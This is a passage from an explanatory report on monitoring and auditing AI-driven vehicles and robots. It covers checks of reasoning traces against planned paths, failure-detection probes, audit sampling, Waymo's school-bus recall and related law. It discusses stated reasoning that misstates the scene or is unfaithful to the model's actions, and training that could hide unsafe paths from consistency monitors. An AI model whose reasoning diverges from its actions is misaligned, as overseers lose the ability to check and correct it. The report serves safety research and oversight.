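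The researchers ran three such planners in simulation, used the best one for each type of situation, and turned its records into short texts. They then trained a small language model to write the text before the path. With three cameras, the share of paths that missed the target by too much fell from 8.3% without reasoning to 6.4% with detailed reasoning. With eight cameras, it fell from 10.1% to 6.0%. Most of this improvement was also achieved with a shorter text that gave only the decisions.

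These texts are faithful to the planner, but not necessarily to the model that learns from them. The model is trained on thousands of examples that pair a text with a path, and it can learn to reproduce both without using one to work out the other. Gao and colleagues describe the reasoning as tied to the action "by construction", which is true of the training data. Their main experiments measure how closely the model's path matches the planner's, not whether editing the text changes that path.

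The better paths show that the reasoning helped the model learn, but it may have helped only during training. Tang and colleagues describe driving models that learn from written reasoning but later act through shorter text or unreadable internal states, because writing out the full reasoning takes too long. If that becomes common, auditors may have no written reasoning to test.

The model also picks up the weaknesses of the systems it learned from. When the researchers used only a planner designed for following cars and changing lanes, about 30% of the paths missed, because that planner handled turns and junctions badly. All the tests took place in simulation, and the model never had to continue driving after its own mistakes.

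### Robots that act on their own words

Most of this research is on driving models, but the same tests would be easier to interpret on a robot arm. If the trace reads "pick up the plastic bowl" and the examiner changes "plastic" to "metal", the bowl the gripper goes to shows whether the action followed the edit. With a driving model, the examiner has to allow for curves in the road and compare a shift of a few centimetres with the effect of blanking the camera to judge whether it matters.

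A robot's design also affects how much its stated reasoning can influence its actions. In SRT-H, the surgical robot tested on pig gallbladders, the text is the instruction one model passes to another, so changing "clip the duct" to "cut the duct" ought to change what the instruments do. Alpamayo's path planner receives images as well as text, so it can plan a path largely without using the text.

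A surgeon who corrects such a robot's next step therefore has more reason to expect the correction to work than a remote agent who edits a driving model's sentence. But the instruction "clip the duct" doesn't explain why the first model gave it at that point, or show whether the model had recognised the right duct. To find that out, an examiner would have to change the images of the duct and see whether the instruction changed too.

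## Checking stated reasoning against planned motion while the robot runs

Tests that edit a model's text or erase objects from its images take repeated runs, so they suit a laboratory better than a moving car. An onboard monitor can run a simpler check of whether the planned path carries out the manoeuvre in the trace. It doesn't have to establish whether the words caused the path. If the text reads "remain stopped" and the planned path has the car pull away, at least one of them is wrong.

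For the taxi opposite the school bus, software would extract the manoeuvre from the reasoning trace ("remain stopped") and describe the planned path in comparable terms (12 metres forward in six seconds). If the two didn't match, it would respond, for instance by holding the brakes. Describing the path is difficult because the trace refers to lanes, gaps and other vehicles, while the path is only a list of positions and headings.

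Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, tested this idea at the University of Virginia, using NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5.

### When a trace is fit to check against

A mismatch means little if the trace is wrong, because a path that departs from a bad instruction may be better than one that follows it. Yu and colleagues therefore counted a trace as reliable only if everything it cited as a reason was visible in the scene, the manoeuvre was safe, and the reasons justified the manoeuvre.

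The researchers built a benchmark called DriveAlignBench from 150 pairs of trace and path. They collected the pairs by running the model in AlpaSim, an NVIDIA simulator, on 3D scenes that NVIDIA had rebuilt from real drives. They first chose scenes to cover all 40 available scene labels. Then they favoured drives in which the model gave a kind of decision or reason that the collection lacked, and sampled at random once new kinds stopped turning up.

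Two of the researchers labelled 20 pairs to settle how to apply the criteria. One of them labelled the other 130, and the second independently labelled ten of those, so 120 pairs were judged by only one person. The two agreed about reliability on nine of the ten shared pairs, which is compatible with a true agreement rate from about 56% to nearly 100%. But they judged reliability without seeing the planned path, so a strange path couldn't make the text look worse.

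Fifty of the 150 traces were unreliable. In 43 of them, the model gave a reason that the scene didn't support, such as a vehicle ahead that was really in the next lane. In seven, it recommended an unsafe manoeuvre, and six were incoherent (six traces failed on two criteria).

The failures were concentrated in the harder manoeuvres. Traces were reliable in 61 of 75 cases of keeping to a lane and 40 of 52 cases of following another vehicle, but in only 16 of 42 lane changes and 3 of 8 cases of yielding. A monitor would be most useful for lane changes and yielding, where a mistake can put the car in someone else's way.

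Of the 100 reliable traces, 26 came with a path that didn't match.

### Telling a bend from a lane change

The researchers built three monitors to find those 26 mismatches automatically. The simplest used a dictionary of 200 phrases to turn the text into standard labels such as "turn left", and derived labels for the path from its speed and curvature. It flagged a pair unless every manoeuvre in the text appeared in the path in the same order. It took about two milliseconds but caught only nine of the 26, and it wrongly flagged 13 of the 74 matching pairs.

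The second monitor gave the text and the path's coordinates to another AI model, the judge, which scored their agreement from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 counted as a mismatch. The judge can handle varied wording, but bends in the road can cause errors because the coordinates measure sideways movement relative to the car's initial heading instead of the lane. The same problem may have affected the KAIST test of left and right.

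In one scene, the trace called for a nudge to the left because a rubbish bin stuck out into the lane. The path matched this, taking the car from 0.96 metres right of the lane's centre to 0.54 metres left of it. But the lane curved right, so the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the initial heading, which made it appear to contradict the trace.

The third monitor added this lane-relative evidence. It took possible routes from a detailed map, measured the path's distance from each route's centre at every point, and chose the route with the smallest sum of squared distances. The judge then received the offsets from that route as well as the raw coordinates. A possible weakness is that the path itself determines which route it is measured against. If the text said "continue straight" and the path drifted onto a motorway exit, the best-fitting route would be the exit, and the offsets would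 be small, as in normal lane keeping. The judge also received the heading changes of the path and the route, which should reveal a sharp turn but might not reveal a gentle fork.

Yu and colleagues compared the monitors by F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that really are mismatches, and recall is the share of mismatches that the monitor flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

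With lane-relative evidence and Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the monitor flagged 25 pairs, 21 of them correctly. Its precision was 0.84, its recall 0.81 (21/26) and its F1 0.82. The table gives each judge's median run out of three, and its last three columns are for the lane-relative monitor.

| Judge | F1, raw coordinates | F1, lane-relative | Mismatches caught (of 26) | Matching pairs flagged (of 74) | Median time |
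|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 21 | 4 | Not measured |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.62 | 0.78 | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.58 | 0.71 | 23 | 16 | 30.5 s |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |

Every judge did better with the lane-relative evidence, mostly by raising fewer false alarms on bends. A small model with this evidence beat a frontier model without it. The researchers also adapted the judges' instructions and examples to the new evidence, so the improvement isn't due to the geometry alone.

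Some of the remaining errors came from reading the text too literally. Qwen3.5-4B rejected a "stop" because the car was still moving at a few centimetres per second. It also rejected a "keep distance" because the car sped up slightly, although its evidence did not show the distance to the vehicle ahead.

### How many unsafe paths a mismatch reveals

A mismatch is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a car may be safe if it stays in its lane even though its stated reasoning was to nudge left. The researchers therefore also labelled whether each path would create a hazard if the car followed it.

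| | Path doesn't match the text | Path matches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe path | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Safe path | 19 | 72 | 91 |

A perfect consistency monitor would flag all 26 mismatches. It would catch seven of the nine unsafe paths, miss the other two because they did what the text said, and flag 19 paths that were safe. If mismatches were unrelated to safety, seven or more of the unsafe paths would be mismatches only about once in 1,000 times. The link is therefore probably real, although the same person supplied most of both sets of labels and may have judged a path more dangerous after noticing a mismatch. Its size is much less certain. With only nine unsafe paths, the true share that a perfect monitor would catch could be anywhere from 40% to 97%.

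The actual lane-relative monitor caught the same seven with every judge, but it also flagged between 18 and 38 of the 91 safe paths.

The calculation leaves out the 50 unreliable traces and the eight unsafe paths that came with them. With those paths included, a monitor that checked only reliable traces would catch seven of the benchmark's 17 unsafe paths. It would also need a way to recognise reliable traces, which a person did in this study. A monitor that checked every trace might flag some of the other eight, but it would approve any path that faithfully carried out a dangerous instruction. For example, one trace in the benchmark called for a nudge left to overtake while a car was approaching in the opposite lane.

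Nine unsafe paths is a small sample, so Yu and colleagues also ran the model through 117 hazardous or unusual scenes and picked out 19 pairs with a reliable trace and an unsafe path. They agreed less often on these, matching on 13 of 19 reliability labels, and kept 15 pairs after discussion. Ten of the 15 were mismatches, so about a third of the unsafe paths again gave the monitor no mismatch to detect. The monitors flagged seven to ten of the 15, depending on the judge, and lane-relative evidence no longer gave a clear advantage. This set contains no safe paths, so it can't be used to measure false alarms.

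These rates don't describe ordinary driving, because the researchers sampled for variety, which overrepresents unusual decisions. Most driving is lane keeping and following, which the model handles best, so both mismatches and unsafe paths should be rarer on a normal trip. When unsafe paths are rarer, a larger share of flags are false alarms. If one path in 10,000 were unsafe and the monitor performed as it did with Opus 5.5, catching seven in nine unsafe paths and flagging 18 in 91 safe ones, only about one flag in 2,500 would point to an unsafe path. The monitor would probably flag fewer safe paths on a quiet road, but the model makes ten plans a second, so even a 1% rate would mean a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

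Training could make mismatches between a model's text and its planned path an even weaker warning of unsafe motion. Foutter and colleagues describe rewarding a model when its text and path agree, without comparing either to what a good driver did. A model trained this way should produce fewer mismatches, but its paths may be no safer. In that case, more of its unsafe paths would match its text, and the check would miss them.

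### Which flags can reach a person

Alpamayo-1.5 plans 6.4 seconds ahead, which sounds like enough time to warn somebody. But the judge uses part of that time, the person uses more, and the car then needs room to brake. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* gives an average reaction time to a takeover request of about 2.7 seconds. At 35 mph, a car that brakes firmly has to start a little over a second before it would have reached the obstacle. With Jev as the judge, the total is

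0.1 + 2.7 + 1.1 = 3.9 seconds

So an average driver could prevent a collision only if it was at least about four seconds into the path. With DeepSeek, the total is 7.6 seconds, which is longer than the whole path. Qwen's verdict would arrive 24 seconds after the path had ended. These times exclude the time needed to prepare the lane evidence, and the hosted judges also need a connection to a data centre.

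A remote agent, who may need several seconds just to read the scene, has almost no chance while the car is moving, but a stationary car can wait. The arithmetic suggests a division of this kind:

| When the monitor flags a mismatch | Response |
|---|---|
| The car is stationary and the path would move it | Hold the car and ask a person |
| The car is moving and a hazard is less than four seconds away | Automatic fallback, such as braking or a safer path |
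| The car is moving and the hazard is further off | Plan again, and alert a driver if the mismatch persists |
| No hazard is in sight | Record the pair for later review |

To sort flags this way, the car needs a source of hazard locations other than the text. It also needs a stricter threshold for emergency stops than for log entries, because an unnecessary stop can cause a crash. When the lane-relative monitor flagged only pairs with the lowest score, 77% to 88% of its flags were real mismatches, but it caught only 27% to 42% of all mismatches. Yu and colleagues suggest this setting for disruptive responses such as a fallback. When the monitor flagged every pair scored 4 or lower, it caught at least 92% of mismatches, but more than half of its flags were wrong, which is tolerable only for logging.

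Waiting for two flags in a row also reduces false alarms. The model replaces its plan every tenth of a second, so a bad plan may be gone before the car has carried out much of it. On 92 pairs with enough history, this rule cut Qwen's false alarms from 16 to 2, but it also cut the mismatches caught from 22 to 15 out of 25. The extra tenth of a second is trivial, but the rule needs a verdict on every plan, or ten a second. Of the four judges, the researchers measured only Jev at close to that speed, and Jev raised the most false alarms. Nobody has published the speed of Opus 5.5, the most accurate judge, on this task.

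A robot can also respond by choosing a different action. In *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a robot model wrote its next step, such as picking up the soup, and then generated several possible movements. Software simulated the outcome of each, and a vision-language model chose the one that best matched the text. This improved performance by up to 15% over earlier methods on tasks that combined familiar skills in new ways. The method suits a robot whose text is usually right and whose movements are more often wrong, which is what Wu and colleagues found on familiar tasks. In a car whose reasoning traces are wrong as often as those in DriveAlignBench, the method could replace a safe path with one that carries out a bad instruction from the trace.

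All the Virginia results come from recorded pairs. No alarm ever changed what the car did, so it is still unknown whether acting on the alarms would make driving safer.

### Monitors that ignore the text

Many robots write no reasoning, so a monitor for them has to use other signals. It can use the model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes to turn a camera image into movement. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes $P^2$*, fitted a linear formula that estimates from these numbers how much of a task remains. If a task normally takes 20 seconds, a quarter of it should remain after 15 seconds. If the formula gives 60% instead, the robot is well behind and the monitor raises an alarm.

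The check takes under a thirtieth of a millisecond and needs only successful attempts for training. In simulation, it gave a failed attempt a higher alarm score than a successful one about 91% of the time. *SAFE* (2025), an earlier detector that also trains on recorded failures, scored 93% in the same test. But the monitor can detect a failure only after the robot has fallen behind. With the threshold set so that 5% of successful attempts raised an alarm, it had caught 19% of failures by the halfway point and 64% by the end.

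It is unclear whether the monitor built by Bhardwaj and colleagues performed best on a real arm. They rank it first and report an average score of 0.78 over six tasks, where guessing would score 0.5. However, the six scores they list average 0.72, and an older monitor, FAIL-Detect, averages 0.76 when calculated the same way. They may have pooled the trials instead of averaging the tasks. The weakest result was for pouring coffee beans, where a spill changes only a small part of the image.

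A robot's planned movements can also show that an attempt is failing. A robot usually plans a series of movements, carries out the first few and plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, found that the overlapping parts usually agree when an attempt is going well and diverge when it is failing. They combined this measure of agreement with a measure of how unusual the model's internal activations are compared with those from its training data. On six real tasks, each measure worked well on some and poorly on others, and the combination was the most dependable. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) starts from a similar premise, that a model's internal signals contain signs of failure that its images and movements don't show.

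These monitors detect when a task is going wrong, but a task can be dangerous even when it is going to plan. For example, a robot arm may be exactly on schedule as it swings a knife past somebody's hand.

Checking planned motion against physical limits tests for danger directly. *ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) predicts where a car and everything around it will be over the next three seconds, enlarges their outlines to allow for error, and checks whether they overlap. If enough recent checks show a hazard, a separate controller takes over, and it returns control only after an unbroken run of clear checks. In simulation, this prevented 64% of the violations by three driving models. Three seconds is too short for the average driver in the calculation above, so the design needs the automatic takeover.

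Companies favour this kind of safeguard too. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard system that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls vision-language models "too slow for real-time control" and uses them for hints about unusual scenes. Another model, the Critic, reviews recorded drives for poor behaviour. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out that such a strict standard also favours the company with the longest head start. NVIDIA is in a different commercial position but has a similar design, and Kani, in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, recommends running the Alpamayo models beside a conventional safety system.

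Such checks can still fail if the software misreads the scene. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) described the path checks a month before a Waymo car passed the school bus in Austin.

ARGUS has a related gap because it treats a car that stays stopped away from a stop sign or red light as stalled, and takes over to get it moving. A taxi correctly waiting opposite a school bus would eventually count as stalled unless someone had added school buses to the list of stop signals. A trace that reads "school bus with flashing lights, remain stopped" contains the reason for waiting, so a monitor that used both the trace and the car's motion could leave the taxi stopped.

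Nobody seems to have tested the two kinds of monitor on the same drives. AlpaSim doesn't supply the traffic-light states that ARGUS needs, so Yu and colleagues compared their monitors with simpler alarms that ignore the text. One type responded to unfamiliar camera images and another to any road user less than two seconds from the car. The best of these alarms caught four of the nine unsafe paths. It is still unknown whether ARGUS would have caught the two unsafe paths that matched their text.

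## Auditing robots after deployment

An alarm that comes too late to stop a car can still be logged for someone to examine later. An audit is a systematic examination of such records, and of the robot's behaviour, against stated criteria. The operator or an outsider can carry it out. It has five steps: keeping a record, selecting cases from it, judging them, fixing whatever went wrong, and checking that the fix worked. The last step is easy to neglect, and it is the one disputed in Waymo's school-bus recall.

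### What the record has to contain

Suppose a taxi that writes reasoning traces has driven past a school bus, and an auditor wants to know why.

| Record | What the auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Camera images and other sensor data | Whether the bus's lights and stop arm were visible to the car |
| Versions of the model, other software, map and hardware | Which update introduced the fault, and which other cars have it |
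| Reasoning trace | What the model wrote before the car moved |
| Planned path, and any safety check that changed it | Whether the plan or a later component set the car moving |
| Executed motion | Whether the car followed the plan |
| The question to the remote agent, the agent's view and the answer | Whether the person made a mistake, and whether the question invited it |
| Times for all of these, from one clock | Whether the answer was out of date when it arrived |

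NHTSA asked Waymo for most of this in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter about school buses. For each incident, it requested the software version, in enough detail to reflect every update, and video from 30 seconds before the possible violation to 30 seconds after. It also requested any video of remote assistance, a rendering of the car's planned paths synchronised with the footage, and a brief explanation of the decision.

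If a robot uses a learned policy, its record also needs to include whatever an auditor requires to run the model again. To test whether the taxi's path changes when the bus is erased from the images, the auditor needs the exact images, the same model version and the random numbers the path planner started from. Without those numbers, the auditor can still run the model many times with and without the bus and compare the averages.

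The reasoning trace takes up far less storage than any other record. A sentence of 100 characters ten times a second comes to 3.6 megabytes an hour, while six cameras at 5 megabits a second each produce 13.5 gigabytes an hour. A company short of storage might therefore keep the text and delete the video. The auditor would then have nothing to check the trace against, even though traces can misdescribe the scene and may have little to do with the planned path. A trace may also leave out the remote agent's input. If a remote agent wrongly tells the car that a bus is inactive, and the trace reads only "bus inactive, proceed", the mistake looks like a failure of the car's vision.

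Traces are still very useful for searching. An auditor can find every drive in which the trace mentions a school bus and the car moved off within ten seconds, then check the video.

### Event recorders and the ethical black box

Most new cars have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of data, such as speed and braking, when the car detects a crash. The Waymo car that passed the bus in Austin in January 2026 did not crash, so this kind of recorder would normally have saved nothing. These recorders also don't store questions sent to a remote agent.

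Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box*, proposed that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously record sensor data and relevant information about the robot's internal state. They argued that investigators would need this record to discover how and why a robot had caused an accident and to properly establish who was responsible. For a robot with a language model, the internal state should include the trace, the planned path and any exchange with a person.

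Their argument is about accidents, but most wrong decisions don't cause one. Robot operators also need to analyse recordings from ordinary operation, as airlines do with ordinary flights. If a car's recorder saves video only when the car brakes hard or calls an agent, nobody can later draw a random sample of its ordinary driving. The recorder should therefore also save some stretches chosen at random.

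### Choosing the cases

An auditor can pick cases at random, focus on the riskiest ones, or start from reported incidents. Suppose a fleet makes a million decisions in a month, 100 of them wrong. A monitor flags 10,000 decisions, including 60 of the wrong ones, and the staff have time to review 10,000. Assume for now that they never miss a mistake.

| Sample | Wrong decisions found | What remains unknown |
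|---|---|---|
| 10,000 at random | About 1 | The causes of nearly all the mistakes |
| All 10,000 flagged decisions | 60 | Whether there are any others |
| Reported incidents | However many people noticed | How common the mistakes are |

Risk-based sampling is by far the best way to find mistakes to fix, but only the random sample provides evidence about the 990,000 decisions that raised no alarm. The staff could split their time, reviewing 5,000 flagged decisions and 5,000 chosen at random from the rest. They would find about 30 mistakes among the flagged decisions and most likely none among the others. To estimate the total, they would count each flagged mistake twice, because they reviewed half of the flagged decisions, and each unflagged mistake 198 times, because they reviewed one in 198 of the rest. A single unflagged mistake would raise the estimate from 60 to 258, so the total would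 remain very uncertain.

Incident-led sampling depends on someone noticing an incident. In Austin, the school district's bus drivers hadn't reported any Waymo cars passing their buses, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district found the violations when an incident in Atlanta prompted it to review its own video. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists a single media report as the basis for its inquiry. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA judged it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before. An incident is most valuable when it prompts a search for earlier cases, because there have usually been some that nobody reported.

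### How many clean cases are enough

The calculation for the 500 clean commands in the Fraunhofer experiment also works for *n* independent random cases in which an auditor finds no failures. The highest failure rate *p* still reasonably compatible with that result is the one that gives it a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

To support a failure rate below one in a million with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about three million clean cases if reviewers notice every failure. If they notice only 80% of failures, the auditor needs 3.75 million clean cases. If they notice 30%, as in the study of physicians who checked AI-drafted messages, the auditor needs ten million. If the audit finds one failure, even reviewers who miss nothing need to check about 4.7 million cases to support the same rate.

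At 20 seconds each, 3.75 million reviews take about 20,800 hours, roughly a year's work for 12 people. A large company could afford that once, but the result applies only to the software that produced the cases, and robotaxi companies update their software often. The version that caused Waymo's school-bus recall reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025, and Waymo had replaced it everywhere by mid-November. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman points out that if an update introduced the fault, the miles Waymo's cars had driven before the update were poor evidence of how they would behave around school buses after it.

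A random sample of driving includes few encounters with school buses, so the overall failure rate can be low even if the rate at bus stops is high. Auditors should sample those encounters separately. A less strict target requires far fewer cases. For example, 3,000 encounters without a failure support a failure rate below one in 1,000.

### Judging a case

Reviewers should write down what counts as a failure before they see the cases. They should judge the scene from the video before they read the trace or learn what happened next, because a plausible explanation makes people more likely to accept a decision. Including some cases with known failures would show what share of failures the reviewers miss, a figure the calculation above requires.

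To decide what to change after a failure, a reviewer needs to judge each step separately. For the taxi that passes a bus after asking an agent, the reviewer should check whether the car saw the stop arm, whether the question was clear, whether the answer was right, and whether the car gave the answer too much weight. If a company records only "agent error", it will retrain the agent and leave the question as it was.

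UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products that Koopman helped write, provides a way to decide when such failures require action. Under the standard, the developer prepares a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe. A safety performance indicator attaches a measurement and a threshold to a claim in that argument. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt, even if nobody has been hurt.

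For example, the claim might be that a taxi illegally passes fewer than one in 1,000 active school buses. If the fleet passed three in its first 500 encounters, the company should doubt the claim, because that would happen less than 2% of the time at a rate of one in 1,000. The choice of threshold matters. Promising to do as well as human drivers wouldn't set a demanding standard in Austin. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* gives a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year there, down from 10,000 to 12,000 before the district put cameras on its buses.

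### How Waymo found and fixed a fault

Waymo explained the fault to the regulator in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that stops them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predict other road users' behaviour. A car waiting for a school bus could now conclude that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road, with the bus's lights still flashing. (A faithful reasoning trace would have been a great help here, because "moving off to avoid blocking the bus" describes the fault exactly.)

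| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | Earliest event that Waymo later attributes to the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its first inquiry, PE25013 |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides to deploy a fix outside the normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix across the fleet in stages |
| 20 November | The Austin school district demands that Waymo stop driving during school-bus hours |
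| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files recall 25E-084, covering 3,067 cars |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens recall query RQ26006 |

In a recall, owners usually bring their cars in for repair. Waymo owns all of these cars and had finished updating them three weeks before this recall, so the recall recorded a change that had already been made. NHTSA had written to Waymo on 24 November to ask whether it had a fix and planned to file a recall for it (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

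It is unclear whether Waymo would have found the fault without outside pressure. Its monitoring picked up the September event, and its engineers identified the fault in October while analysing a rise in the rate of such events, which is how a safety performance indicator should work. But Waymo doesn't say which day in October they found it, so it may have been after the federal inquiry began on the 17th.

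### The cameras on the buses

The Austin district had cameras on all 519 of its buses, which were a valuable check because they didn't depend on Waymo's software. If a car fails to recognise that a bus is loading children, its log may show no sign of a violation, but the bus's camera still films the car going past. The camera can't show why the car didn't stop, so an investigator needs both records. In the January 2026 case, the NTSB had both video and the exchange between the car and the agent.

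Few robots are recorded by a camera independent of their manufacturer. Koopman notes that reports of robotaxi violations in Atlanta depended on people seeing them happen, and he suggests that school districts consider bus cameras when robotaxis arrive. A hospital or warehouse could install a fixed camera that the robot's manufacturer doesn't control.

The footage also suggests that the recall covered only part of the problem. The district released video of 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, but Waymo attributed only 12 citations to the fault. At least seven of the 19 therefore probably had another cause. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that some cars hadn't stopped before passing, whereas the fault affected cars that had stopped or were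 stopping. Even if the fix worked as Waymo intended, it could have left other ways for a car to pass a bus, including a remote agent's wrong answer.

### Violations after the fix

The district said in its letter of 20 November that five violations had occurred since Waymo announced the software update on 5 November. But the district's 19 videos end on 14 November, three days before Waymo finished updating the fleet. The cars involved may therefore still have been running the old software, which weakens the violations as evidence against the fix.

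By mid-January, the district had counted five more violations, for a total of 24. Before the fix, there had been about 1.5 a week. At that rate, about eight would have been expected in the roughly five and a half school weeks between 17 November and mid-January, allowing for holidays. If the rate hadn't changed, there would still have been an almost one in five chance of seeing five or fewer. The problem therefore continued, but these counts can't show whether the fix reduced it.

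An assistant chief of the district's police told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning". The comparison is a little unfair, because the same software drives Waymo's whole fleet. But shared software should make correction easier, since a fix that works reaches every car within days.

### What the recall query establishes

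NHTSA closed its first inquiry in November 2026 and opened RQ26006, which covers 2,895 cars. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the filing, reports that "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after 17 November 2025. NHTSA wants to know what caused the later incidents and has kept their total number confidential.

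According to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March. Waymo also said that it would answer NHTSA's questions and welcomed further discussion of recall procedures for software that changes over time.

During a recall query, NHTSA is still asking whether the fix worked and has not found that it failed. If the answers don't satisfy the agency, it may demand a new or wider recall.

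The fix may have had an effect even if most incidents came after it, because the fault was widespread for only about two months and the period after the fix may be several times as long. For example, if there were 20 incidents in the eight school weeks before the fix and 30 in the 30 school weeks after it, most would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.5 to one.

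According to NHTSA, most of the incidents happened after the rollout ended, which suggests that the public counts are far from complete. News reports still give 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. All 19 in Austin happened before the rollout ended, so if NHTSA counted them, it must know of at least 20 later incidents. The district's public count to mid-January includes only five later incidents.

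Waymo's statement has a similar weakness. A car gets a citation only if a camera or a witness records the violation, and few school buses are on the road in summer. The statement also leaves out how many buses the cars encountered. If Waymo's cars had encountered 3,000 active, camera-equipped buses since March without a citation, the rate of illegal passes would probably be below one in 1,000. If they had encountered 300, we could conclude only that the rate was probably below one in 100. NHTSA asked Waymo how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, but the answer isn't public.

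The same number would help settle whether the cars are better than people. When Waymo announced the recall, it said the fix had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. Early in 2026, Koopman roughly estimated that they were perhaps ten times worse.

### Testing a fix before relying on it

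Waymo told NHTSA that it had validated the fix before installing it, but the recall report doesn't describe the test or the result that would have counted as failure. The bus cameras could have provided a simple test. If the fix had done nothing, the rate of 1.5 violations a week would have produced an average of three in two school weeks, and the chance of seeing none would have been *e*^−3, or about 5%. Two school weeks without a violation would therefore have been good evidence of some improvement, but evidence of a 90% reduction would have taken 20 such weeks. Austin issued its 20th citation by 1 December, two weeks after the rollout ended.

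If the fault is still there, such a test exposes children to it. Koopman mentions that Waymo could have reduced the risk by putting safety drivers in the cars, though it would then have had to count their interventions as failures.

Waymo and the district ran a test in early December. The district provided its parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for four hours. This was a sensible way to collect examples of different lights and stop arms. But a parking lot has no traffic for a stopped car to block, and the district recorded two or three more violations afterwards.

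Waymo was more cautious when its cars drove into motorway construction zones. In May 2026, after seven had entered active construction lanes near San Francisco, it restricted motorway driving until it could identify and address the causes, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). It began updating the software in mid-June and resumed motorway driving nine days later. This fix doesn't seem to have been enough either. In November, The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported another recall over closed lanes and another halt to motorway driving, after California had barred the cars from its motorways.

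Still, the restriction limited the danger while Waymo worked on the fault. The Austin school district made a comparable request, asking Waymo to stop running its cars for about eight hours each school day. Waymo refused, so it had to rely on its first fix being right.

### Outside audits of remote assistance

The programme behind the wrong answer about the bus in January had passed TÜV SÜD's audit the year before, according to Waymo. Other outsiders have examined different parts of Waymo's operation, and some of their results are more public than others.

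| Examiner | What it examined | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| TÜV SÜD | Remote-assistance training, procedures and practice | The conclusion, as reported by Waymo, without an error rate |
| Austin school district | Illegal passes filmed by its buses | Videos and a count |
| NHTSA | Waymo's records, video and software changes | Its questions, but not the total number of incidents |
| NTSB | The January event and similar ones in Austin | A preliminary account, with a final report to follow |

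Certification companies normally charge the business they examine, so Waymo presumably paid for TÜV SÜD's audit. That doesn't make the conclusion wrong, and companies pay their financial auditors too. The audit's scope is a bigger limitation. An auditor can confirm that agents receive training and requalify on schedule without learning how often they answer correctly. One wrong answer a few months later doesn't contradict the audit, because the audit's public conclusions didn't cover error rates.

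A company can also commission an outside review and publish unwelcome results. After one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how it had dealt with regulators. In January 2024, Cruise released the firm's report, which criticised Cruise's leadership, and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

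Measuring the error rate of remote agents would take little work. Suppose an auditor wanted to show that agents wrongly clear fewer than one in 1,000 active school buses. The auditor, not the company, would draw a random sample of recorded requests that involved an active bus, and reviewers would check each answer against the full video. If reviewers caught 80% of wrong answers, they would need to check 3,750 cases and find no errors. At 20 seconds per case, that is about 21 hours of reviewing, which three people could do in a day.

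## What the law requires of overseers and records

Most oversight rules require a person who is present or within reach and has some way to stop the robot. Far fewer require proof that this person would notice a mistake and correct it in time. A law requiring anyone to measure the error rate of a company's remote agents is hard to find, although three people could do it in a day.

The rules differ by type of robot and by country, and several of the best-known ones don't apply yet.

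| Law | Robots it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Some robots sold as regulated products, such as surgical robots | Passed in 2024, applies to products from 2 August 2028 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Factory, warehouse and other working robots | Passed in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027 |
| UN Regulation 157 | Cars that keep their lane at Level 3 | In force in the countries that apply it |
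| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Self-driving vehicles | Passed in 2024, full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 |
| US federal crash-reporting order | Vehicles with automation at Level 2 or above | In force |
| California Vehicle Code, section 38751 | Vehicles with no human operator on board | In force |
| California SB 1246 | Mostly the same vehicles | Signed on 30 September 2026, applies from 1 July 2028 |

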